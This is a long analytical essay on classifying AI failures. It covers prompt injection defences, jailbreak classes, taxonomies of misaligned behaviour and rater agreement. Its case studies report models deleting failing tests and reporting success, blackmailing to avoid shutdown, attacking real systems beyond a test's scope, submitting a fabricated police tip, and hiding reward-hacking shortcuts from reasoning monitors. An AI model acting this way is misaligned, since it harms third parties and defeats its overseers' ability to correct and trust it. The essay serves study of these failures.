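Another difference would remain even with better engineering. The online shop never has a reason to treat a surname as a command, but a user may tell an assistant to read a colleague's email and do what the colleague asks. The assistant then has to decide which instructions in the email to follow and which to ignore, based on what the user meant.

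In its notes to CWE 4.20, MITRE argues that the difference between control and data is "not necessarily as deep" as people in AI believe. CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether the behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or training data. On this view, an assistant that emails secrets to a stranger has a familiar kind of weakness even if the mechanism is new. This is a good reason to classify prompt injection as a software weakness, but it doesn't show how to fix it. MITRE acknowledges in the entry for CWE-1427 that a model often has no way to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

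Other researchers have responded by building the boundary outside the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's email. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it won't send a message to an address hidden in an email unless a written policy allows it. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

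Like a parameterised query, CaMeL fixes the structure of the task before any outside text arrives. Just as SQL placeholders can't stand for table names, CaMeL works poorly when the next step is supposed to depend on the outside text. It also doesn't stop a malicious email from causing a summary of that email to be false.

The NCSC is right about the model, but the analogy with SQL injection still holds for much of the application. SQL injection is still common more than 20 years after a general fix became available. Even a complete fix for prompt injection would therefore probably take a long time to reach every product, whatever the technical differences between the two.

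### What is a class worth if nobody can close it?

Vassilev gives a mathematical reason to doubt that filters will ever stop all jailbreaks and prompt injections. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, he extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Vassilev argues that, similarly, any finite set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through.

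The result shows that such prompts exist, but not that an attacker can find one in an afternoon. A new guardrail that raises the search from ten minutes to three months of expert work helps a lot, even though such prompts still exist. A system could also avoid the problem by refusing every request, so the limit matters only for systems that people would want to use.

The proof does not affect most of the useful repairs for prompt injection. Bishop's approach was to list the conditions an attack needs and remove any one of them. The GitLab attack needed four, one for each row of the table: an outsider's text reached the model, the model followed its instructions, the assistant could read the private issue, and the contents could get out. Vassilev's result applies to the second condition. Developers control the other three largely with ordinary code. Willison similarly warns against combining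 access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out in one agent.

Ma and colleagues' tests of repairs fit this approach. When an attack depended on the model's output, they replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of asking a model to produce new ones. A repair passed only if the application stayed safe after the model had failed. Such repairs are hard to get right. Of the AI-written patches they analysed, 72 per cent passed either the security tests or the tests of whether the program still worked, but not both.

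Phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, is a useful comparison. Training has never stopped people from falling for it. Companies have had more success with security keys that work only on the genuine website, because an employee fooled by a fake site has nothing useful to hand over. "Phishing" remains a worthwhile class even though nobody can make people impossible to fool, because companies that recognize the problem as phishing know to buy the keys.

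The same reasoning changes what counts as carelessness. The NCSC judges whether a flaw is unforgivable by how easily the developer could have prevented it. By that test, a developer is much less to blame when a new and clever injection succeeds against its model than when its assistant could send private files to any address on the internet, an ability it didn't need.

Jailbreaks are harder to contain than prompt injections because the answer itself is often the harm. A developer can take away an email assistant's power to send messages, but a chatbot can give someone instructions for making a nerve agent just by writing text. The remaining options are to keep the dangerous information out of the model, restrict who can use it, or check answers before users see them. The first two can take useful answers away from legitimate users, and the third is another guardrail that a jailbreak might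 get past.

Classes of jailbreak technique are most useful for testing. A developer who patches a model against a jailbreak framed as a thriller can try other fictional settings, then leave a whole class of techniques out of training and see whether the model resists it anyway. If the model resists only the classes it trained on, the safeguard works against familiar techniques and probably little else. Developers have to repeat the test for each new model, because later training can reopen a gap that earlier training had narrowed.

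## How should misaligned behaviour be classified when its cause is unclear?

Developers should classify misaligned behaviour by what the model did, and record the suspected cause in a separate field with the evidence for it. They can often see the behaviour in the record of a run, whereas finding the cause can take weeks of experiments, and the first explanation is sometimes wrong. The cause still matters, because two models can do the same thing for different reasons and need different fixes.

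### No attacker and no faulty line

A programming agent may delete the tests its code can't pass and then report success, even though nobody attacked it. In that case there is no malicious text to examine, and its developers can't point to a faulty line of code because the behaviour comes from billions of parameters that training adjusted together.

Anyone classifying a behaviour first has to decide whether it was wrong, but the intended behaviour is only partly written down. A user may have asked an agent to get the tests to pass without saying that it must not delete them. Nearly everyone would call deleting them a failure, but people would disagree about an agent that installs a missing program without asking. Krsul's web browser example raised the same problem, because the user had expectations that no written policy contained. An agent can do far more than a browser, so people have many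 more unwritten expectations of it.

The same act can have different causes. An agent that deletes failing tests may have been rewarded in training for passing test results, however it obtained them. It may have mistaken the tests for leftovers from an older version, or the user may have told it to "clean up the failing tests". Developers would change the training in the first case, give the agent better information about the project in the second, and ask for clearer instructions in the third.

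Researchers can't directly check which explanation is right. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this *chain of thought* can be incomplete or misleading. Researchers can also study a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it works, but these are hard to interpret. More than one explanation can also be correct, depending on the viewpoint and level of abstraction, as with the xterm flaw. For example, "the agent was trying to get a passing report" and "the training rewarded passing reports" can both be true.

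### Sorting by behaviour

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, define ten failures mainly by what a model does. Besides jailbreaks and prompt injection, their list includes:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
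| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source it was given does not support |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

The best argument for classifying misaligned behaviour by what the model did is that people can act before they know the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its testing environment or tries to escape from it. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, whatever caused the behaviour. Anthropic's alignment researchers also argue for collecting concrete cases, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, so that other developers can measure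 similar failures and build safeguards against them.

A label that describes only behaviour also remains correct if the explanation for that behaviour changes. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model took "unsanctioned actions" in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The term means only that the actions went beyond the intended scope of the test, so Anthropic could accept the label and investigate the reasons separately.

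However, many familiar labels depend on more than the observed behaviour. "Deception" in the table requires the model to know that its statement is false, so classifiers cannot apply the label from the statement alone. "Reward hacking" requires a judgement about what the user really wanted. Krsul wanted classifiers to rely on features they could observe in the item itself, and by that standard "told the user that the tests had passed when it had deleted them" is a better first entry than "deceived the user". Classifiers can add "deception" once there is evidence that the model knew its statement was false.

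### The lists in audits and system cards

Developers usually publish a *system card* that describes how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers, among other things, the model's safeguards, its behaviour when working autonomously, its broad alignment, its tendency to reward hack and its possible misuse for making weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also a safety report, puts "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" under one heading.

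These lists help a company decide whether to release a model and what to watch afterwards. Keeping the categories the same also lets the company compare one model with the next. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much detail is possible. It reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. The first rate could still mean nearly 100 cases per million outputs.

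Comparing companies is harder, because an agent that exceeds its permissions may count under Google's combined heading but not in a separate Anthropic figure for reward hacking. Some categories also depend on consequences. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report used "sabotage" for autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and left out sycophancy and *test-hardcoding*, in which a model writes code that gives the expected answers to the tests without solving the problem. That boundary makes sense in a report on catastrophic risk, but a developer trying to repair a model may find that the same tendency leads to behaviour on both sides of it.

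### Sorting by presumed cause

Researchers who sort misaligned behaviour by cause often separate two ways training can go wrong. In the first, the developers specify the wrong goal. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an example in 2016. They trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets again and again, and never finished the race.

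In the second, the developers reward the right thing, but the model learns a goal that matches it only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It could still play competently, but it had apparently learned to reach the end of the level.

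This scheme is useful because each class points to a repair. The boat's developers needed to reward finishing the race. Langosco and colleagues' reward was already correct, but they could make the mistake less common by moving the coin in some of the training levels. A label such as "pursued the wrong goal" would apply to both programs, so a developer couldn't use it to choose between these repairs.

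The two causes are easy to separate in a simple game, where researchers wrote the reward and can move the coin. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text and then from many kinds of training task, so its developers may not know which part caused a particular behaviour. The classes can also overlap. A critic could also call the coin problem bad specification, since the researchers never specified what should happen when the coin was somewhere else.

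Anthropic's account of blackmail by its models shows how hard it is to confirm a cause. In tests, some earlier Claude models threatened to reveal personal secrets to avoid being shut down. heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, from May 2026, quotes the company's belief that the behaviour came from "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". Anthropic changed its training and reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on these tests.

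This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation but doesn't establish it, because better training could suppress blackmail whatever its cause. The perfect scores are also ambiguous, since a model that has lost the tendency to blackmail and a model that notices the test would both get full marks. Anthropic said in the Haiku 4.5 system card that the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, and that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

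### The analogy with human disorders

The best reason to borrow psychiatrists' methods is that they also have to classify behaviour whose causes they often can't see. In 1980 the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-III) set aside most theories about causes and defined disorders by lists of symptoms, so that psychiatrists with rival theories could use the same names.

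*A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018), an early attempt to apply psychiatric diagnosis to AI, describes four signs that clinicians use to identify a disorder: deviance, distress, dysfunction and danger. Three of these carry over to a model fairly easily, but distress is a doubtful sign, since a model can write that it is suffering because it was trained on text in which people said the same.

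*Psychopathia Machinalis*, which Nell Watson and Ali Hessami published in 2025, sorts 32 kinds of AI dysfunction into seven groups. In "synthetic confabulation", for example, a model confidently produces plausible falsehoods. Watson and Hessami present the medical language as an analogy. The names are memorable, and a long catalogue can prompt an auditor to look for problems that a short list of familiar failures would leave out.

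*M-CARE* (2026) uses a medical format for case reports and sorts its first 20 cases by causal mechanism. As a warning, it cites Thomas Sydenham, who in the seventeenth century grouped fevers by whether they came and went or stayed constant. Malaria, typhoid and an infection of the heart's lining can all produce fevers that come and go, but each needs a different treatment. *M-CARE* therefore separates problems in the "Shell", which developers may be able to fix by rewriting the prompt, from problems in the "Core", which may require more training. Its classes can overlap, so one case can have both a distant cause in training and an immediate conflict between the model and its instructions.

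That link to repair is more useful than the medical names, and it works without them. The names can mislead when they suggest that a model and a patient share a process. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets out what a researcher would have to show to establish that:

1. Something changed in the machine, and its history caused the change. This needs a comparison.
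2. Only a process shared with people explains the change. This needs evidence that excludes other explanations.
3. The process is the proposed one and not a rival. This needs an experiment on which the competing theories predict different results.

The label "confabulation" would be hard to justify by these standards. In people, confabulation often follows damage to memory. A language model that has learned to continue text plausibly can invent a recollection without ever having had the memory, so similar output can come from a different process. Developers can use the word as a nickname for the behaviour, but they shouldn't choose a repair based on it.

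### How evidence changed a diagnosis

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that their targets were part of a simulation.

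By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought the models showed *biased reasoning*, selectively interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to pursue the task even when it could do harm. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

The new diagnosis relied partly on *resampling*. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the original run, edit the evidence in front of it, and see whether it acts differently. The results separated three models that had done much the same thing:

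| Model | What it did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed | Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | It stopped when it realised they were real, but in most reruns it continued |
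| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target | It knew the company was real but assumed it was allowed to attack, and did so much less often after hints that nobody had authorised it |

"Unauthorised access to a real system" is an accurate label for all three cases, and a company that only wants to block such attacks may need no further detail. The differences matter for fixing the models, because a clearer statement of which targets were allowed would probably have helped Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 might have carried on even if the exercise had looked more like the real internet.

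Other methods gave weaker or less consistent evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of single steps without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real, which suggests that the model could interpret the evidence but that something in the long history had biased it. Direct questions were less reliable, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

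Biased reasoning and recklessness fall between a behaviour and a root cause. They explain the attacks better than "unauthorised access" does, and developers can test for them, but they don't explain why the models reason that way. Anthropic searched the models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but more alignment training reduced the problem on a new test. An imperfect diagnosis can therefore lead to a useful repair, though both the diagnosis and the test came from the company that built the models. METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

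### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts a further set of incidents into four categories of behaviour. One is "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

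On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's tip, which said that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect. The police treated the tip as spam and did not pass it on to investigators. Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and the police called the delay unacceptable.

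The model may not even have broken a rule. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The model could have followed its instructions, in which case the instructions were bad. But a false tip in a murder case could also count as destructive, because it can waste investigators' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person.

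Several of the labels above fit to some degree. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, hallucination is the easiest to support, since the model referred to a description that the page did not contain. Deception fits less well because, although the model had certainly seen nobody in the street, the label would require evidence that it internally represented the statement as false, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone pressured it to lie. Reward hacking is possible if the model treated a submitted form as a completed task regardless of what the form said. Google's "overreach" covers only the decision to contact the police, while "synthetic confabulation" covers only the invented sighting.

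Anthropic's own category also doesn't capture that the message was false, since it would include a truthful message that nobody had asked the model to send. Two entries would describe the case better, one for sending a message to a real organisation without permission and one for the message being false. Both can be observed without relying on a theory about the model.

To choose between causes, researchers could rerun the task many times from the moment the model reached the page, changing one thing each time:

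| Possible cause | Change to the task | Result that would support it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took the page for a mock-up | State that the page is live and that police read the tips | The false tips stop | Make clear which sites are real |
| The model fills in any form with plausible text | Replace the tip form with other forms, such as a request for a repair | It invents facts in those too | Train it on cases where the right response is to leave a form alone |
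| The model puts finishing the task above avoiding harm | Explain the harm that a false tip could do | It acknowledges the harm and still sends the tip | Train it to stop in such cases |
| The instructions left a gap | Add a rule against sending forms | The false tips stop | Keep the rule |

The last test is the weakest, because a rule against forms might stop the tips whichever explanation was correct. The rule would still be worth adding, as a length check was worth adding to fingerd. But if the model generally invents facts to complete a task, it could also do so in an email or a medical record, where the rule would not help.

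We can infer little about the cause from the limited harm. Anthropic said that the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact, and in this case that was partly because the police discarded the message. A different police force might have responded to the same behaviour by sending an officer to look for witnesses.

### A count that fell while the problem grew

Google's work on Gemini shows why developers need to know how they detected a behaviour before they count it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report.

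During training, features of the model's solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who tracked only the words in its reasoning would have mistakenly thought that the training was working.

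If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned shortcuts fell by only about a tenth. The 61 per cent drop is so much larger because it is a drop in word counts, which can also fall when the model mentions a shortcut more briefly or in other terms. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

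A class defined as "the model discusses a shortcut in its reasoning" therefore measures how openly the model writes as well as how often it misbehaves. Where they can, developers should identify reward hacking from the solution itself, for instance by testing whether the code works on cases outside the tests, and record separately whether the model mentioned it. If the two counts move in opposite directions, as they did here, developers can see that a change in how often the model mentions shortcuts does not reflect a similar change in how often it takes them.

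A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor when nobody has penalised that reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on its hacking incidents. The monitors would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

### Ten failures with clear tests

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that behavioural classes can lead to repairs. For each of the ten failures they studied, they had five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, try to fix it in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test cases), and the agent tried again.

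The score for each benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that the new model had achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the original model scored 0.6 and the new one scored 0.8, with a maximum of 1, the method closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. Suppose a method closes 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 0.43, but the geometric mean is 0.32, and it would be zero if the method had closed none of the gap on the third. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving its score on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

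For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had made proposals. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues found reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded them. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

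The repairs may have made the models worse at following precise instructions. Every model's score fell, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the failures. These drops were within the margin of error, but the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### Did the definitions make the repairs possible?

The agents needed some definition of a failure because they improved their methods by comparing scores. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark an agent has nothing to improve against. But a name and one test were not enough, because when agents worked on only one benchmark for a failure, their results did not generalise. The full set of benchmarks for jailbreaks, by contrast, used three different kinds of attack.

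The choice of problems also made the repairs easier. Chen and colleagues accepted a failure only if they had benchmarks with enough test cases, had a model that did neither too well nor too badly on them, and could get a result within about an hour. They did not compare clear definitions with vague ones under the same conditions. The experiment therefore shows that agents can repair failures that are well defined, quick to test and common in small models, but not how much each of these advantages contributed.

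Even these failures have names that are broader than what was tested. Chen and colleagues note that lying under pressure and lying on instruction have different mechanisms, and that a repair for one may not work for the other. They chose each unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents had used. Their success with "deception" therefore covers only lying under pressure, and a developer who read only the class name could easily overestimate what the method can repair.

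Sydenham faced the same problem with fevers, but Chen and colleagues handled it without a complete theory of causes by dividing the behaviour according to circumstances that a tester can reproduce. They then fixed the behaviour in one of those circumstances. Similarly, researchers could divide "sends false information" into cases where the model has a form to complete, cases where a user asks it to lie, and cases where telling the truth would make it fail a task.

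The results on larger models suggest that the tests can be somewhat looser. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. An AI auditor invented new scenarios instead of using fixed questions, and an AI judge scored the behaviour against a written description. The best version scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test, which guards against the ambiguity in the blackmail scores. But researchers had already studied the ten failures for years, and the results depend on whether the AI judge applied the descriptions correctly.

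Biased reasoning is a better example of a vague failure that became easier to work on. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as in the hacking incidents, partly because none included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real. After the incidents, Anthropic built tests with those features and measured which models failed. Newer models did better, though Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of the simulated reruns, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

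This approach will take longer to work for some failures. Chen and colleagues expect trouble with behaviour that appears only after days of work, because an agent can't try hundreds of repairs if each needs a long run. They also expect trouble with behaviour so rare or new that nobody has written a test for it. In July 2026, the false tip was one of these new behaviours. Developers can now build a benchmark from it, but they would need to vary the organisation, the form and the instructions, or a model might learn only to stop sending false tips to the Philadelphia police.

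## How well do people and AI judges agree on labels for model failures?

People usually agree on whether a jailbreak worked, and they can agree on why a team of AI agents failed after spending time settling the definitions. They agree less when a label depends on something missing, such as progress or a check. AI judges often match people's labels closely enough to look reliable, but some miss nearly every case of the failure that researchers want to count.

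### MAST and its 14 failure modes

Developers sometimes split a task among several AI agents, such as one to write code and another to review it. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of 2025, classifies the failures of such teams. It is based on a study of seven systems on more than 200 tasks and has 14 *failure modes* in three groups: faults in the specification (an agent does not follow its task description), breakdowns between agents (one ignores another's input) and poor checking of the result.

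Six expert annotators labelled failures, measured their agreement, revised the classes and tried again. They ended with a kappa of 0.88, higher than in any of the experiments on ordinary software defects.

The annotators were trained and had helped write the definitions, which explains part of their agreement score of 0.88. Annotators who have argued about a definition know what their colleagues mean by it, and a team can merge or redefine any class that keeps causing arguments. A newcomer who had only the written definitions might do worse.

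Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, brought in a new rater for a taxonomy of their own. They collected 1,196 failures of AI agents from GitHub and 397 from research papers, and asked four questions about each. In a pilot, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between classes were unclear. They rewrote the definitions and trained a second person on separate examples. This person then labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from papers without seeing the earlier labels:

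| Question | Possible answers | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the agent, something outside it, or both responsible? | 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| What type of failure was it? | 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| At what stage of the work did it arise? | 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Which of the agent's abilities was involved? | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

These are good results for a newcomer, especially with 65 types to choose from. The GitHub material often included logs and descriptions of the fix, which the outsiders labelling software defects from short reports did not have. The task was also easier than classifying failures from scratch, because the raters didn't have to agree on where one failure ended and the next began. An AI model had already divided the reports into single faults, and people had checked the divisions.

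### Does MAST fit new data?

Li and colleagues matched their 65 types to MAST's 14 modes and found that 63 per cent of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Much of the gap comes from a difference in scope, since MAST is about how agents work together and the most common GitHub type was a fault in an outside service or tool.

Even deciding which failures MAST covers was hard. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, whereas their matching of types had implied 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 failures, a kappa of only about 0.3.

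Other researchers have found that MAST's modes don't always fit the systems they study. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private context. Three of MAST's modes, including the loss of conversation history, assume a shared process and do not arise there. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that settled on a midpoint when estimating a probability together, a failure that fits no single MAST mode cleanly. A kappa calculated on the original systems does not measure how well people would agree on cases like these.

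### Labels for things that did not happen

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people separately labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems, using four categories that could overlap. They agreed least on repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.37. An agent that tries the same step three times may be stuck, or it may be sensibly retrying after a temporary fault. People therefore need a rule for when retrying counts as stalling, which the researchers later wrote.

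The same three people agreed better on where a run had gone wrong. All three picked the same step in 74 per cent of cases, and at least two did in 96 per cent, so a developer could often find the right place to look even when the raters disagreed about the label.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged, among other things, whether agents had properly established the facts they shared, for instance by confirming a count before relying on it. Kappa was 0.40. Like stalled progress, a missing confirmation gives raters no visible event to point to, and they have to decide whether the agents needed to confirm the fact.

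Some high agreement figures come from having reviewers check existing labels, which is easier than choosing labels themselves. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in online services, had two reviewers accept or reject ready-made labels for 180 failures. They agreed 97.2 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. But a reviewer who sees a plausible label has little reason to think of a better one, so these figures do not show that two people working from scratch would have chosen the same labels.

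### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, and its founders based it partly on CVE. Its several taxonomies include one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which records the harm, and Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which records the technical causes. By 2024, annotators had classified 214 incidents under the CSET scheme and 188 under GMF, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues report in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that the database had reached 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but that contributors filled in the optional taxonomy fields inconsistently.

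CSET's labels went through several stages of review and audit to keep them consistent, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Review probably improves the labels, but readers can't tell how often the first annotators disagreed unless the project publishes their original answers.

GMF's annotators have a harder job because they must infer technical causes from public reports, which are often short or incomplete. In the first 41 incidents, they marked 51 per cent of their labels as "potential" rather than "known" and listed an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022)). Two careful annotators could easily produce different lists without either being wrong. Because the uncertain causes are marked, users at least know not to count them as established.

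*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) measured agreement on AI security incidents with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people share by the number of different tags they used in total. If one person chooses "chatbot", "data leak" and "public" and another chooses "data leak", "public" and "insider", they share two of four tags, so the index is 0.5. Three of the taxonomy's own designers averaged 0.71, while ChatGPT's overlap with them was about 0.55. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the designers tagged only five incidents and the index does not correct for chance agreement.

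### Did the jailbreak work?

People agree fairly well on this question. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes 400 responses that three annotators sorted into failed, partially successful and successful jailbreaks, with an alpha of 0.82. Alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters, and the version used here treats "failed" versus "partial" as a smaller disagreement than "failed" versus "successful". In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose from six classes and reached a kappa of 0.80 on 40 responses from one model and 0.70 on 38 from another.

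Most of the difficulty is in labelling responses that fall between refusal and full compliance. Suppose someone asks a model how to steal card details, and it explains how to protect them. The model has not refused to talk about card theft, but it has given the user nothing harmful. Bin Safi classified such answers as evasion, not refusal. This raised agreement among three graders on contested responses from 49 to 74 per cent. It also lowered the share of responses labelled as refusals by 8.9 percentage points, although the model's answers had not changed. Two studies with different rules for evasive answers could therefore report different refusal rates for the same model.

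### How AI judges label, and what they miss

Researchers often have thousands of responses to label, so they use another model as a *judge*. They give it the original request, the response and a *rubric* that defines the classes, and it returns a label or a score. They then compare a sample of its answers with people's labels.

Mu ran six judges on the same 400 human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions, scores the response on each and combines the scores. It matched people's judgement of success or failure on 92.3 per cent of the responses. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. The same team built JADES and this collection of responses, which could have favoured JADES, but it also came first on a second collection built by the makers of a rival judge.

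The second collection also shows why raw agreement can mislead. People counted 73 of its 330 responses as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every response unsuccessful would have agreed with them 78 per cent of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, agreed with people 85.5 per cent of the time, but people had labelled more than a third of the responses it called successful as unsuccessful.

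Bin Safi found a more serious case when eight judges labelled the same 900 responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, never chose compliance, so a company that relied on it would have concluded that none of the attacks worked. It still agreed with the reference judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78 per cent of responses, because the reference judge had labelled 72 per cent of all the responses as refusals. The reference judge found 128 compliant responses, and people who labelled a small sample estimated that the true share of compliant responses was about twice as high.

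The rubric probably contributed to the error. It described evasion partly as retreating into fiction or educational overviews, and many jailbreaks ask for harmful information in those forms. A judge that goes by the style of an answer will label the nerve-agent thriller as evasion even if it contains complete instructions. Across two sets of 900, the reference judge labeled 41 responses to fictional prompts as compliant, but neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Google's small Gemma model labeled any of them compliant. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, which takes no extra effort and would have revealed the problem immediately.

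AI judges can also flag harmless responses as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that one AI judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent, as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, had matched people on 88.3 per cent of the 400 responses in Mu's test, but its accuracy here was as low as 45 per cent on one model's responses to plain requests.

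The samples explain much of that difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out every response that the first judge considered safe, including the obvious refusals that raise a judge's score. Its result therefore applies only to contested responses. Some attacks, however, produce many of these. In a *best-of-N* attack, the attacker tries many small variations of a prompt, up to 10,000 in this study, and researchers usually count the attack as a success if the judge flags any of the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about ten out of 10,000, even if none contained harmful information.

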